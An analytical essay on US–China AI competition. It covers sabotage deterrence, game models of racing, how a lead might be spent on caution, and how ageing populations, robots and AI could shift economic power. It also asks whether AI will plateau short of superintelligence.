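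In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the threat deters only if decision-makers already believe in it. They also expect any such deterrence to be temporary because chips and algorithms will keep improving, presumably to the point where a state could hide a dangerous project in a smaller data centre. Covert attacks are the least likely to start a war, but a leading state that never notices them has no reason to stop.

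Delaney puts the chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will delay AI by at least six months at about 25 percent. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China would resort to sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war:

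0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

These are one researcher's judgements, and the last two would change a good deal if either government made its intentions clearer. But a six-month delay would erase the American lead as it stood in 2026.

### Protecting AI instead of threatening it

Mazarr would rather make an attack pointless. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its own. He also proposes better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and preparing society for accidents and attacks that involve AI. The promises would be hard to enforce, but the physical protection would work even if neither side trusted the other.

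His case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and at different times in different fields. Neither side would then face a moment when it had to act or accept defeat. He adds that most reports on Chinese officials' views suggest they see the competition this way. If AI research became largely automated and progress accelerated sharply, these officials might change their minds before the protection was ready.

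In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also focus on surviving the transition, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. They want the United States to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. Under their strategy, the country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI weapons.

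Rideout conflicts directly with MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to remain vulnerable so that no state dares to seek dominance, whereas Frelinger and Mueller want to protect them so that no state gains by attacking. Rideout seems the better choice if leads stay short, because an attack would then be more dangerous than the lead. But if one state could gain permanent dominance, protecting its data centres would remove one of the few ways to stop it. A rival that expected this might attack while the protection was still being built.

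### Game models of the race

Some of the incentives to race are easier to see in a simple model. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. One of them will build AGI. The winner gets A and the other gets B, but if either hurries, both pay a cost c for the added risk of accidents, misuse or war. At equal pace, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one hurries, the other's chance falls to x. Hurrying alone therefore pays if

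(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Suppose winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and x is 25 percent. The left side is then 20. The table gives each country's expected result when the shared cost is 10 and when it is 30.

| What the countries do | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one hurries | 70 for that country, 30 for the other | 50 for that country, 10 for the other |
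| Both hurry | 50 each | 30 each |

With a cost of 10, each country does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and get 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, neither gains by hurrying if the other keeps the normal pace. But a country that expects its rival to hurry should hurry too, since it will bear the cost anyway. Two countries that both prefer caution could still race because each distrusts the other. This is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly, since it lets each country check what the other is doing.

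They also consider countries that earn something from ordinary AI in each round until AGI arrives. Caution is easier to sustain if it brings higher earnings and AGI seems far off. In the example with a cost of 10, if each country fixes its pace at the start and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a cautious country has to earn only about 1.1 more per round than it would as the only one hurrying. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 10 more. A belief that AGI is close can therefore end cooperation that would otherwise have lasted.

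The outlook is worse when states can sabotage each other. In the first game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but their incentives lead them to sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes growing risks that both countries share, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage keeps states from racing, whereas in Root's model sabotage is the outcome both states would like to escape.

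### Spending a lead on caution

Abraham and colleagues consider two countries that start level, but a country that is ahead has less to gain from hurrying. In the example above, suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning at the normal pace. Hurrying can add at most 10 percentage points, which are worth 8, less than the shared cost of 10. This is the basic argument for using a lead to develop AI more carefully. But if hurrying raises the follower's chance from 10 to 35 percent, the follower gains 20, so it has good reason to hurry.

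How long the leader can afford to be careful depends on how much it slows down. If it has a lead of L months and slows to a fraction s of the follower's pace, the lead runs out after

L / (1 − s) months.

A leader six months ahead can work at half speed for a year, or at three-quarters speed for two years, before a follower at full speed catches up. A follower that relies on copying may slow down too, because it has fewer new models to copy. If the leader works at half speed and this slows the follower to three-quarters of its old pace, the lead lasts two years instead of one.

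The usual argument against caution is that it lets the rival catch up. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If the rival is also less careful, a cautious leader may give up its advantage without making anyone safer, since an AI that escaped control in one country could harm every other. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a greater than 10 percent risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

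The leading country can use the extra months to learn how to make AI safer, and it can share what it learns with the follower, which would protect both. In an analysis of five overlapping AI races, RAND argues that managing risk well can become a national advantage if damaging AI incidents become more common. A country that recovers quickly from such incidents may be able to keep using AI when others have to stop.

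A voluntary pause by a single company is a poor way to use a national lead, because the company's closest competitor is likely to be in the same country, as OpenAI was when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. He also reports that companies used to sometimes hold models back for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testers typically had only a few days to a few weeks to test them. A government could remove the pressure from domestic competitors by slowing all its companies at once, but it would still have to worry about other countries.

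An agreement between Washington and Beijing would deal with that. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and Delaney expects that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably also accept limits on its own AI. Hendrycks and colleagues are more sceptical of a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

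Verification is difficult because civilian and military AI are often the same technology, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in Kreps and colleagues' collection. Inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware. Those standards could make some weapons easier to count, but they would not reveal whether a civilian laboratory was close to superintelligence. Kreps suggests tracking chips and electricity use, which would be more useful for detecting that, at least while training the best models requires very large data centres.

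Any talks between the two governments would therefore have to settle how quickly each could detect cheating. Even a short lead helps here. If both sides agree to stop and the follower secretly continues, a leader that was six months ahead and discovers the cheating after three months is still three months ahead. If the two had started level, the honest side would be three months behind.

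## Whether AI can replace the workers that ageing countries lose

Over several decades, population change could shift the balance of power as much as a lead in AI could. China's workforce is shrinking, while America's is still growing slowly. If AI and robots can replace the missing workers, ageing will do less harm to China, Japan, South Korea and much of Europe.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) is the usual source for projections to 2100. The table gives its central figures in millions, as Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye list them in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026).

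| Country or region | Births per woman, 2020–2025 | Population in 2024 | Population in 2100 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.57 | 345 | 421 | +22% |
| China | 1.02 | 1,419 | 639 | −55% |
| Western Europe | 1.54 | 199 | 185 | −7% |
| South Korea | 0.72 | 52 | 22 | −57% |

The number of people in their main working years changes even more. China had 660 million people aged 25 to 54 in 2017. On these projections it will have 459 million in 2050 and 170 million in 2100, while the American figure rises from 133 million in 2017 to 147 million in 2100. China had five times as many people of this age as the United States in 2017, but would have less than 1.2 times as many in 2100.

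China's population fell by 3.4 million in 2025, the fourth yearly fall in a row, according to Ganglani (2026) in *China's elderly now outnumber children for the first time*. The country now has about 223 million people aged 65 or over and 213 million children under 15.

Projections for the 2040s are fairly reliable because most of the people who will be working then are already alive, but projections for 2100 are much less reliable. In 2017 the UN expected China to have 1.03 billion people in 2100, and by 2024 it had cut that projection by almost 40 percent. Sun (2024), in the South China Morning Post, reports that the UN gives China a 50 percent chance of losing more than half its population by the end of the century. Axios' *China on track for massive population decline* (2025) reports that the US Census Bureau's own projections also show a steep decline.

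American population growth depends on immigration. The UN assumes about 1.3 million net arrivals a year from mid-century on. If immigration had stopped in 2025, the population would fall to 268 million by 2100.

### How much extra productivity a shrinking workforce needs

Economists often estimate the effect of a smaller workforce with the formula

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a).

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is the number of workers. A is productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of capital and labour, and a is the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital. For small changes, the growth rates add up:

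growth of Y = growth of A + a × growth of K + (1 − a) × growth of L.

If the workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year, output growth falls by 0.6 percentage points when the capital share is 0.4 and by 0.4 points when it is 0.6. Productivity growth has to rise by the same amount to offset this. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to the fall in China's population aged 25 to 54 since 2017.

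| Capital share | Extra productivity growth needed if the workforce shrinks 1% a year | Extra productivity China needs by 2050 | Extra productivity China needs by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 points a year | 24% | 126% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 points a year | 16% | 72% |

An extra 0.6 points a year is a lot by historical standards but modest compared with what many people expect from AI. The extra growth needed roughly doubles after 2050, when China's prime-age population is due to shrink by about 2 percent a year.

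A high capital share does not protect a country by itself. Without the extra productivity growth, firms with fewer workers eventually need fewer machines too, so capital shrinks along with the workforce. Output growth then falls by the full percentage point, whatever the capital share.

AI makes up for the effect of China's ageing on the balance of power only if it raises growth more in China than in the United States. If it adds 0.6 percentage points to growth in both countries, China's output returns to the path it would have followed with a stable workforce. But the American economy also grows 0.6 points faster, so China's relative position keeps getting worse.

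### When machines can do a whole job

In the formula above, capital makes workers more productive but cannot take their place. Suppose that machines could do everything a worker does. If M is the number of such machines, counted by how many people's work they do, the formula becomes

Y = A × K^a × (L + M)^(1−a).

A country could then build machines to replace the workers it loses. Between 2017 and 2050 China loses an average of about 6 million people aged 25 to 54 each year. If a machine that could replace one of them cost $50,000, replacing each year's loss would cost $300 billion, or 1.4 percent of China's 2026 output at market exchange rates. If the machines wore out after ten years, China would be buying about 18 million a year by the third decade, for $900 billion. No such machine exists and the price is invented, but the calculation suggests that expense alone would not rule this out.

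Population size would matter less as the number of machines grew. If machines did four times as much work as people, losing 1 percent of human workers would reduce total labour by only 0.2 percent. At a capital share of 0.4, output would fall by 0.12 percent, compared with 0.6 percent without the machines. An ageing country with factories, chips and electricity would be in a better position than a young country without them. The machines could also help build more machines, which is how Davidson's self-reinforcing growth begins.

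Machines will probably be able to do some jobs long before others. If they could do half of all work and none of the rest, a country could lose half its workers before it ran short of labour, provided the remaining workers moved to the jobs machines could not do. But a 50-year-old welder cannot easily become a nurse. A workforce that shrinks by 1 percent a year takes 69 years to halve. China's prime-age population, however, is due to fall by 74 percent between 2017 and 2100, so automating half of all work would not be enough to replace the lost workers.

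### A model of ageing and AI in 17 regions

Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye have built the most detailed model of how ageing and AI together could affect national economies. It divides more than 150 countries into 17 regions, some of them single countries such as the United States, China, India and Russia. The people in the model grow up, work, save, retire and die by the age of 100. It uses UN figures for births, deaths and migration. Workers have high, middle or low skills, and capital moves freely to wherever it earns the most after tax.

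Each region can produce in two ways. It can keep its 2017 technology or use a frontier technology, which relies more on capital and highly skilled workers and less on everyone else. Every year it chooses whichever gives more output, so it uses the frontier technology if

output with frontier technology / output with 2017 technology > 1.

A simpler case with one kind of worker shows why a region might refuse. Measure capital and labour in units that reflect how productive they are. With the same inputs, raising the capital share from a to a* multiplies output by

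(K / L)^(a* − a).

If the ratio of capital to labour (K/L) is 2, raising the capital share from 0.34 to 0.60 increases output by about a fifth. If K/L is 0.5, the same change reduces output by about a sixth, because production now depends more on capital, which is scarce. In the full model, capital can also move into a region that switches to the new technology, but a region with cheap labour and little capital may still do better with the old one.

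Benzell and colleagues model AI as a rise in the frontier technology's capital share. The American share was 34 percent in 2017. Under "business as usual", it continues its trend since 1980 and reaches 37 percent by 2050. It rises about four times as fast under "accelerating AI", reaching 44 percent by 2050, and about ten times as fast under "transformative AI", reaching 60 percent. The shares then stay constant until 2100.

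The model was run with the UN's 2017 projections and again with its 2024 projections, with the same productivity assumptions. The table gives each country's share of world GDP in percent.

| Population projection and AI scenario | China 2050 | United States 2050 | China 2100 | United States 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, business as usual | 20.3 | 13.8 | 25.6 | 11.2 |
| 2017, transformative AI | 16.4 | 26.1 | 29.5 | 20.3 |
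| 2024, business as usual | 19.2 | 14.3 | 14.9 | 14.4 |
| 2024, accelerating AI | 18.8 | 16.8 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| 2024, transformative AI | 15.6 | 26.7 | 16.9 | 25.3 |

Under business as usual, the new population projections lower China's share in 2100 from 25.6 to 14.9 percent and raise the American share from 11.2 to 14.4 percent. Almost all of the change comes from the number of workers, since output per worker grows at nearly the same rate under both the old and new projections. By 2050, the new projections lower China's share by only about one percentage point.

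Transformative AI makes a difference much sooner. By 2050 it raises American output 90 percent above business as usual and lowers China's by 17 percent. By 2100 China's economy is 39 percent larger than under business as usual, but the American economy is 115 percent larger. On Beckley's measure of net resources, the American advantage in 2100 would be about 3.4 to 1 with transformative AI and 1.4 to 1 without it.

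In this model, AI makes up for the missing workers in the world as a whole but not in China. World output in 2100 is $942 trillion with transformative AI and the new projections, compared with $852 trillion under business as usual and the old projections. China's output is $160 trillion in the first case and $218 trillion in the second.

Other population changes could matter nearly as much as AI. If the United States ended immigration in 2025, its share in 2100 under business as usual would be 9.2 percent and China's would be 15.9 percent. The United States would lose about half as many percentage points from this as it would gain from transformative AI. If women everywhere had half a child fewer on average than the UN expects, China's share would fall to 11.3 percent, while the American share would rise to 16.5 percent because immigration would continue.

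### Why AI widens the American advantage in the model

Transformative AI raises the demand for capital, and capital earns the most in the United States. In the model, the United States has the highest productivity of any region in 2017 and lower taxes on companies than China. Savings from the rest of the world therefore pay for much of American automation. In 2050 American output is $41 trillion higher than under business as usual, but world output is only $6 trillion higher. The other regions together produce about $35 trillion less because capital they would have used has gone to the United States.

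China has less reason to adopt labour-saving technology because its average wage in 2017 was about a fifth of the American one. Under business as usual, China switches to the frontier technology in 2024. Under accelerating AI it waits until 2037, and under transformative AI until 2042, for its wages to rise enough to make switching worthwhile. The United States switches in 2018 in all three scenarios. India, Brazil and most of Africa do not switch before 2100.

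China could use its version of the frontier technology as soon as it appears, but it waits because of its wages. The American advantage here therefore does not come from having better AI models a few months earlier. The results concern what happens after AI has spread, so a longer or shorter American lead in models would not change them.

### Testing the assumed American edge

The American advantage depends heavily on an assumption about productivity. On a scale where American productivity in 2017 is 100, in the model it rises to 137 by 2100, while China's rises from 37 to 104. China catches up rapidly, but the United States is still about a third more productive.

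Benzell and colleagues chose these figures to match long-range growth forecasts that other economists published in 2019. Those forecasts extrapolate each country's past growth, so they contain no evidence about which country will use advanced AI better.

AI makes the edge more important. When capital can move freely, a more productive country attracts more of it, which raises its output per worker again. Output per worker is then proportional to

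A^(1 / (1 − a)).

With an edge of a third, the United States would produce about 1.6 times as much per worker as China at a capital share of 0.4, and 2.0 times as much at 0.6. With an edge of 10 percent, the ratios would be 1.2 and 1.3.

With no edge, total output would roughly follow the number of workers. China would have 170 million people aged 25 to 54 in 2100 and the United States 147 million, so China's economy would be about 16 percent larger. With an American edge of 10 percent and a capital share of 0.6, the American economy would be about 10 percent larger than China's. In the model with transformative AI, it is 49 percent larger. These rough comparisons ignore differences in skills and taxes, but they show that a smaller edge would remove most of the American advantage.

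The assumption that capital moves freely is even more doubtful for two rivals. Under business as usual, in 2050 Chinese savers own $518 trillion of assets while China uses $308 trillion of capital. Americans own $100 trillion while the United States uses $220 trillion. Foreigners would therefore own much of American industry, with China the largest source of the money. Neither government seems likely to allow that, because the American government would worry about Chinese ownership and the Chinese government would have little reason to let its country's savings build up American industry.

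If each country could use only its own savings, China would have 68 percent more capital in 2050 and, at its capital share of 0.41, about 23 percent more output. The United States would have 55 percent less capital and about 25 percent less output. These figures exaggerate the effect, because Chinese savers would earn less at home and might save less, and the United States could still borrow from its allies. But a model in which Chinese savings finance American automation is a poor guide to a period of hostility between the two countries.

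The adoption rule is also too simple for China. The model applies a single adoption decision to the whole country, based on average wages and capital, but a car factory near Shanghai can automate while farms inland continue to use cheap labour.

### Whether ageing makes countries automate faster

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, find that countries that age faster install more industrial robots. They attribute this to a shortage of the middle-aged and younger workers who do most of the manual work in factories. The shortage raises these workers' wages, and firms replace them with machines once the machines cost less.

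"Demographics and Automation", a paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, compares ageing across countries with the increase in robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2014. It measures ageing by the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. A rise of 10 percentage points in that ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3 over the period. Ageing alone explained about 35 percent of the differences between countries in robot adoption. In 2014 the United States had 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with 13.8 in Japan, 17.1 in Germany and 19.7 in South Korea.

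A country that automates quickly might also attract young immigrants, which would make ageing's effect on automation look smaller than it is. To allow for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its past birth rates and found that ageing had a very similar effect. They also found that current and future ageing predicted robot use but past ageing did not, as one would expect if firms look ahead when they buy machines.

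Ageing also speeds up automation in the model by Benzell and colleagues, but only slightly. Replacing the 2017 population projections with those of 2024 brings China's switch to transformative AI forward from 2044 to 2042. Low wages delay the switch and have a much larger effect than ageing. Japan, Germany and South Korea were already rich when ageing pushed them to automate. In many economies today, birth rates fall at an earlier stage of development, as the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* points out. These countries can run short of young workers while labour is still cheap.

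The evidence on robots may not carry over to AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no effect of ageing on the use of computers, which they see as helping workers rather than replacing them. If firms use AI mainly as an assistant, ageing countries may be no quicker to adopt it than others. If AI replaces workers, ageing should speed up its use, though perhaps in different jobs from those robots do. Industrial robots replace manual workers, while language models so far do mostly office work, which older people can continue to do for longer.

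The extra robots are also few compared with the missing workers. With 1.6 extra robots per thousand workers, each robot would have to do the work of about six people to make up for the loss of 1 percent of the workforce. Faster-ageing countries also export more automation machinery, so rivals can buy much of what they develop.

Falling birth rates have not yet slowed economic growth, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026), which summarises work by Acemoglu and three other economists. However, this finding covers a period when the world's population was still growing. When births fall, a country has fewer children to support for about two decades before it has fewer workers. In the low-birth version of Benzell and colleagues' model, world output is 1.3 percent higher in 2050 and 32 percent lower in 2100.

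### China's robots

China already automates far more than its wages would suggest. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) counts 2,027,000 industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024, about twice as many as three years earlier. China installed 295,000 that year, or 54 percent of new installations worldwide. These figures are hard to reconcile with a model in which cheap labour could keep China on its 2017 technology until the 2040s.

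Ageing is only part of the reason China is using more robots. IntelliNews' *China increasing its lead in robot technology use* also mentions rising labour costs and Beijing's ambition to upgrade its industry. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the centre of the industrial system, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Some of these robots may therefore have been installed because of government policy rather than because they were cheaper than workers.

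The total of 295,000 new robots also reflects the size of Chinese industry. Asia as a whole had 131 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024, compared with 204 in North America and 267 in Western Europe, according to the International Federation of Robotics. To offset China's yearly loss of 6 million people aged 25 to 54, each new robot would have to do the work of about 20 people. If installations kept growing by 7 percent a year, as they did in 2024, they would double in ten years, and each robot would then have to replace about ten people. Industrial robots seem unlikely to offset the loss alone, so China would also need software and more versatile machines.

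China's more important advantage may be that it can make the robots itself. Chinese manufacturers supplied 57 percent of the robots sold in China in 2024, up from about 28 percent earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025). If AI becomes good enough to run general-purpose robots, the country that can build the most of them could add to its labour force fastest, even if its AI models were six months behind. The United States would have to build up its own robot industry or buy robots from China.

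### Pensions and care

Automation can replace what retired people used to produce, but somebody still has to pay their pensions. If pensions rise in line with average income, their cost is

pensions as a share of output = average pension / income per head × retirees / population.

If the average pension is 40 percent of income per head and 30 percent of people are retired, pensions cost 12 percent of output. If AI doubles everyone's income, pensions double too and still cost 12 percent. A government can reduce that share by letting pensions grow more slowly than other incomes, but then pensioners fall behind everybody else.

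AI also makes it harder to pay for pensions with a tax on wages, which is the usual method. If pensions cost 12 percent of output and wages are 60 percent of output, the tax has to be 20 percent. If AI reduces wages to 40 percent of output, the tax has to be 30 percent. In Benzell and colleagues' model, China's payroll tax rises from 11 percent in 2017 to 38 percent in 2100 under business as usual. Under transformative AI, the tax reaches the model's limit of 45 percent by 2050, and the government has to cut pensions.

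China could still afford the pensions if it taxed something other than wages. In the same model, transformative AI lowers China's average tax burden in 2100 from 44 to 26 percent of income, because the economy is so much larger. Benzell and colleagues conclude that governments would have to tax consumption or capital instead of wages. Consumption is probably easier to tax, since owners of capital can move it abroad.

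China's pension system is already under strain, and the money Beijing spends to support it cannot go to weapons or data centres. In 2019 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences warned that the state pension fund could run out of money by 2035, Ganglani notes. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Население Китая может сократиться на 60 млн человек в течение 10 лет* (2026) reports that subsidies to China's social insurance funds reached a record 2.9 trillion yuan ($425 billion) last year, about a tenth of general government spending.

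A simpler remedy is for people to work longer, which adds workers and reduces the number of pensioners. China is gradually raising its retirement age to 63 for men, 58 for women in white-collar jobs and 55 for women in blue-collar jobs. These ages are still low enough to raise further, and AI could help people work longer by taking over the physically hardest tasks.

Care for the elderly is harder to automate than factory work, because carers lift, wash and reassure people in homes that are all different. A country where 5 percent of workers look after old people would need 15 percent if the number of old people doubled while the workforce shrank by a third. It would still need 10 percent if robots and monitoring software let each carer look after 50 percent more people.

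The head of a British care company told the Financial Times (2026) that in the long run he expected "carers accompanied by robots". He sells such technology and so has a reason to overstate what it can replace, yet he still expects carers to be needed. Benzell and colleagues' model cannot represent a continuing need for carers in particular because it has only one product, so a worker freed from a factory is as useful as one freed from a hospital.

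### Consumers and recruits

If AI moves income from workers to owners of capital, who save more of it, an ageing country may produce more than its households want to buy. It would have to export the surplus, invest it or have the government buy it. Exporting could become difficult if other countries raised tariffs to protect their own industries. But weak consumer demand may matter less for the balance of power than for living standards, because the government can use the spare capacity to build drones and ships.

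A country whose population shrinks also loses some influence abroad. Foreign companies and governments tolerate a lot to keep access to 1.4 billion Chinese consumers. If there were half as many, each would have to spend twice as much for the market to stay the same size. Higher incomes from AI could make that possible, but only if they reached ordinary households.

Armed forces need young people, and machines can fill only some military jobs. China is unlikely to run out of recruits. Vedomosti reports that the country had 7.92 million births in 2025. China's armed forces have roughly two million members. If they replaced a quarter of them each year, they would need 500,000 recruits, or about 6 percent of the people born in 2025. If births halved, they would need about 13 percent. That would be harder but still feasible, especially for a government that can conscript.

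Smaller countries have fewer people to spare for their armies. An army of 500,000 would be about 1 percent of South Korea's population today and 2.3 percent in 2100. Drones and automated sensors could guard much of a border with fewer soldiers, but they need operators and mechanics, and civilian employers will compete for the same technically skilled young people. Occupying a city or training an ally's army would still take many soldiers.

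## Whether AI will stop between an ordinary tool and superintelligence

The number of workers and soldiers that machines can replace depends on how capable AI becomes and how long it stays at that level. AI could remain a tool that helps people do their jobs faster, as spreadsheets did, or it could become superintelligent. It could also settle somewhere in between, doing much but not all of the work that people do today.

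### What counts as an intermediate outcome

In an intermediate outcome, AI can do a large share of human work with little supervision, but the best people are still at least as good as AI at some work that matters for national power. Directing scientific research and commanding armed forces are plausible examples.

AI also has to stay between an ordinary tool and superintelligence long enough for countries to reorganise their economies and armed forces. If it went from human level to superintelligence in two years, no country could do this in time. Twenty years is a reasonable minimum, because major technologies have usually taken more than a decade to spread through armies and industries.

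Whether an outcome is intermediate depends on how capable AI becomes, not on the size of one country's lead. If American and Chinese AI both did half of all office work for decades, the outcome would be intermediate even if neither country led. If one country reached superintelligence three months before the other, its lead would be short, but the outcome would not be intermediate.

### Reasons AI might stop short of superintelligence

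One reason to expect an intermediate outcome is that AI's abilities are uneven. In their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, the US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, call this possibility "bounded and jagged" intelligence. In this scenario, AI excels at mathematics or programming but struggles with judgement, creativity and some physical tasks, and its progress reaches limits, at least for a while.

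Attempts to automate AI research show this unevenness. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine-learning paper from start to finish. Three failed while the agents were running or evaluating their experiments. The fourth produced a paper that got into a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

Six months later, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote them to grade the results. The agents managed all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may prefer their own approach to a question. Still, the difficulty had apparently shifted from running experiments to deciding what was worth doing.

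A few weak skills can hold AI back a great deal. Suppose a project needs 20 different skills, and AI performs each well enough 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. It would complete the whole project only 36 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent if each skill were 99 percent reliable. Uneven abilities could therefore keep AI at an intermediate level for years, but fixing the last few weaknesses could end that period suddenly. The intermediate level would be a lasting outcome only if developers could not fix those weaknesses, which is most likely for skills like judgement, where it takes a long time to learn whether a decision was right.

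AI developers could also run short of compute, energy or data. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander expects a worldwide compute bottleneck around 2028. He thinks it could slow progress more than he expects if better algorithms turn out to depend on having more compute.

If a shortage of chips or electricity cut the yearly growth of the world's AI computing capacity from about 3.3-fold to 1.3-fold, the increase that now takes one year would take four and a half. If AI's progress depended on compute alone, ten years of progress at the current pace would then take about 45 years. A large enough slowdown would therefore lead to an intermediate outcome even if AI's abilities had no fixed ceiling. But better algorithms could make up for some of the missing compute.

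Data could limit AI progress because developers train AI largely on what people have written. Alexander thinks this makes it easier to improve AI up to human level than beyond it. In a scenario called "Plateau", CFG, a European think tank, imagined that by 2026 a "data wall" would limit progress and models would still make mistakes on basic reasoning tasks. That has not happened on schedule. Developers can create new training material without people when a computer can check the answers, but this is harder in politics or strategy.

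Slow physical experiments are another possible limit. Alexander points out that people usually discover new technology by tinkering with what they already have. If each generation of technology takes more than a year to spread widely enough for people to tinker with it, no AI could produce a century of progress in one year. If a century contains 20 generations of technology, an AI would have to finish one every 18 days to fit them into a year, but a clinical trial may have to follow patients for six months.

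Alexander answers his own argument by saying that technological progress has already sped up by many orders of magnitude since ancient times. A simpler reply is that slow experiments limit what a superintelligence can build, not how intelligent it can become. AI could be better than every scientist alive and still have to wait for experiments to finish. Its owner would have superhuman hackers and planners at once, but would get new materials and weapons only years later.

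Some jobs may stay with people even if AI could do them, but that gives no reason for AI's abilities to stop growing. In his newsletter *Import AI 445*, Jack Clark (2026) describes the economist Adam Ozimek's argument that customers prefer people to machines in some kinds of work. Audiences still watch human chess players, for example, although computer programs beat all of them. A government choosing a code-breaker, however, is unlikely to care whether a person does the work.

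Governments or companies could also slow AI down on purpose. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 458* (2026) that an orderly slowdown would probably be good if it were possible. Without a coordinated, global slowdown, he expects development to continue very fast. Alexander gives a 15 percent chance that talks would produce a well-designed pause if the United States decided today to seek one with China.

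*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post on how the transition to advanced AI might end, argues that even a global moratorium or a balance of sabotage threats would delay superintelligence by a few decades at most, and gives this as a reason not to expect a stable intermediate state. But a few decades would be long enough for both countries to adopt the AI they had and for China's workforce to shrink considerably. A delay of that length is a lasting outcome for the balance of power, even if superintelligence eventually follows.

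### Reasons AI might not stop

Human ability is not an obvious stopping point for machines. Alexander notes that in many fields AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level within a few years, and that the distance from expert to genius is smaller. He adds that chess and Go programs took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone.

That describes Go better than chess. A Go program beat a professional in 2015 and the world's top-ranked player in 2017. A chess program first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and one won a match against the world champion in 1997. Both games also end with a clear result, which makes improvement much easier than it is in diplomacy.

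Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, and they argue in their essay "AGI is not a milestone" that no threshold of ability will lead to sudden impacts. If human level is not special, AI may pass it without stopping, but passing it may not change much.

Superintelligence could also come from AI that improves itself. Clark thinks developers may soon build an AI system that can design its own successor, and that this would start a process that transforms the economy. The process would lead to superintelligence quickly only if the feedback were strong enough to keep progress accelerating, and current evidence doesn't settle whether it is.

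Even if the feedback is strong enough, it may improve only some abilities. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. An automated laboratory that kept whichever changes raised its AI's test scores could produce an AI that is extraordinarily good at those tests but still can't run a foreign ministry. This argument casts more doubt on general superintelligence than on a dangerous lead, because an AI that was superhuman only at programming and AI research could still give its owner a large advantage.

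Competition makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was not racing, China would start racing "overnight". This seems right as long as everyone believes large gains are close.

Competition can also reduce investment. If rivals can copy a breakthrough within months, the company that paid for it may never earn its money back. Sullivan and Feldman think investors would then spend less on frontier models. Governments could pay instead, but they would have less reason to if AI seemed to be levelling off. So competition makes an intermediate outcome less likely while progress is fast, but may help prolong one once progress slows.

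### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known case against expecting superintelligence any time soon. Narayanan and Kapoor count important technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". They use the phrase as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that acts on its own.

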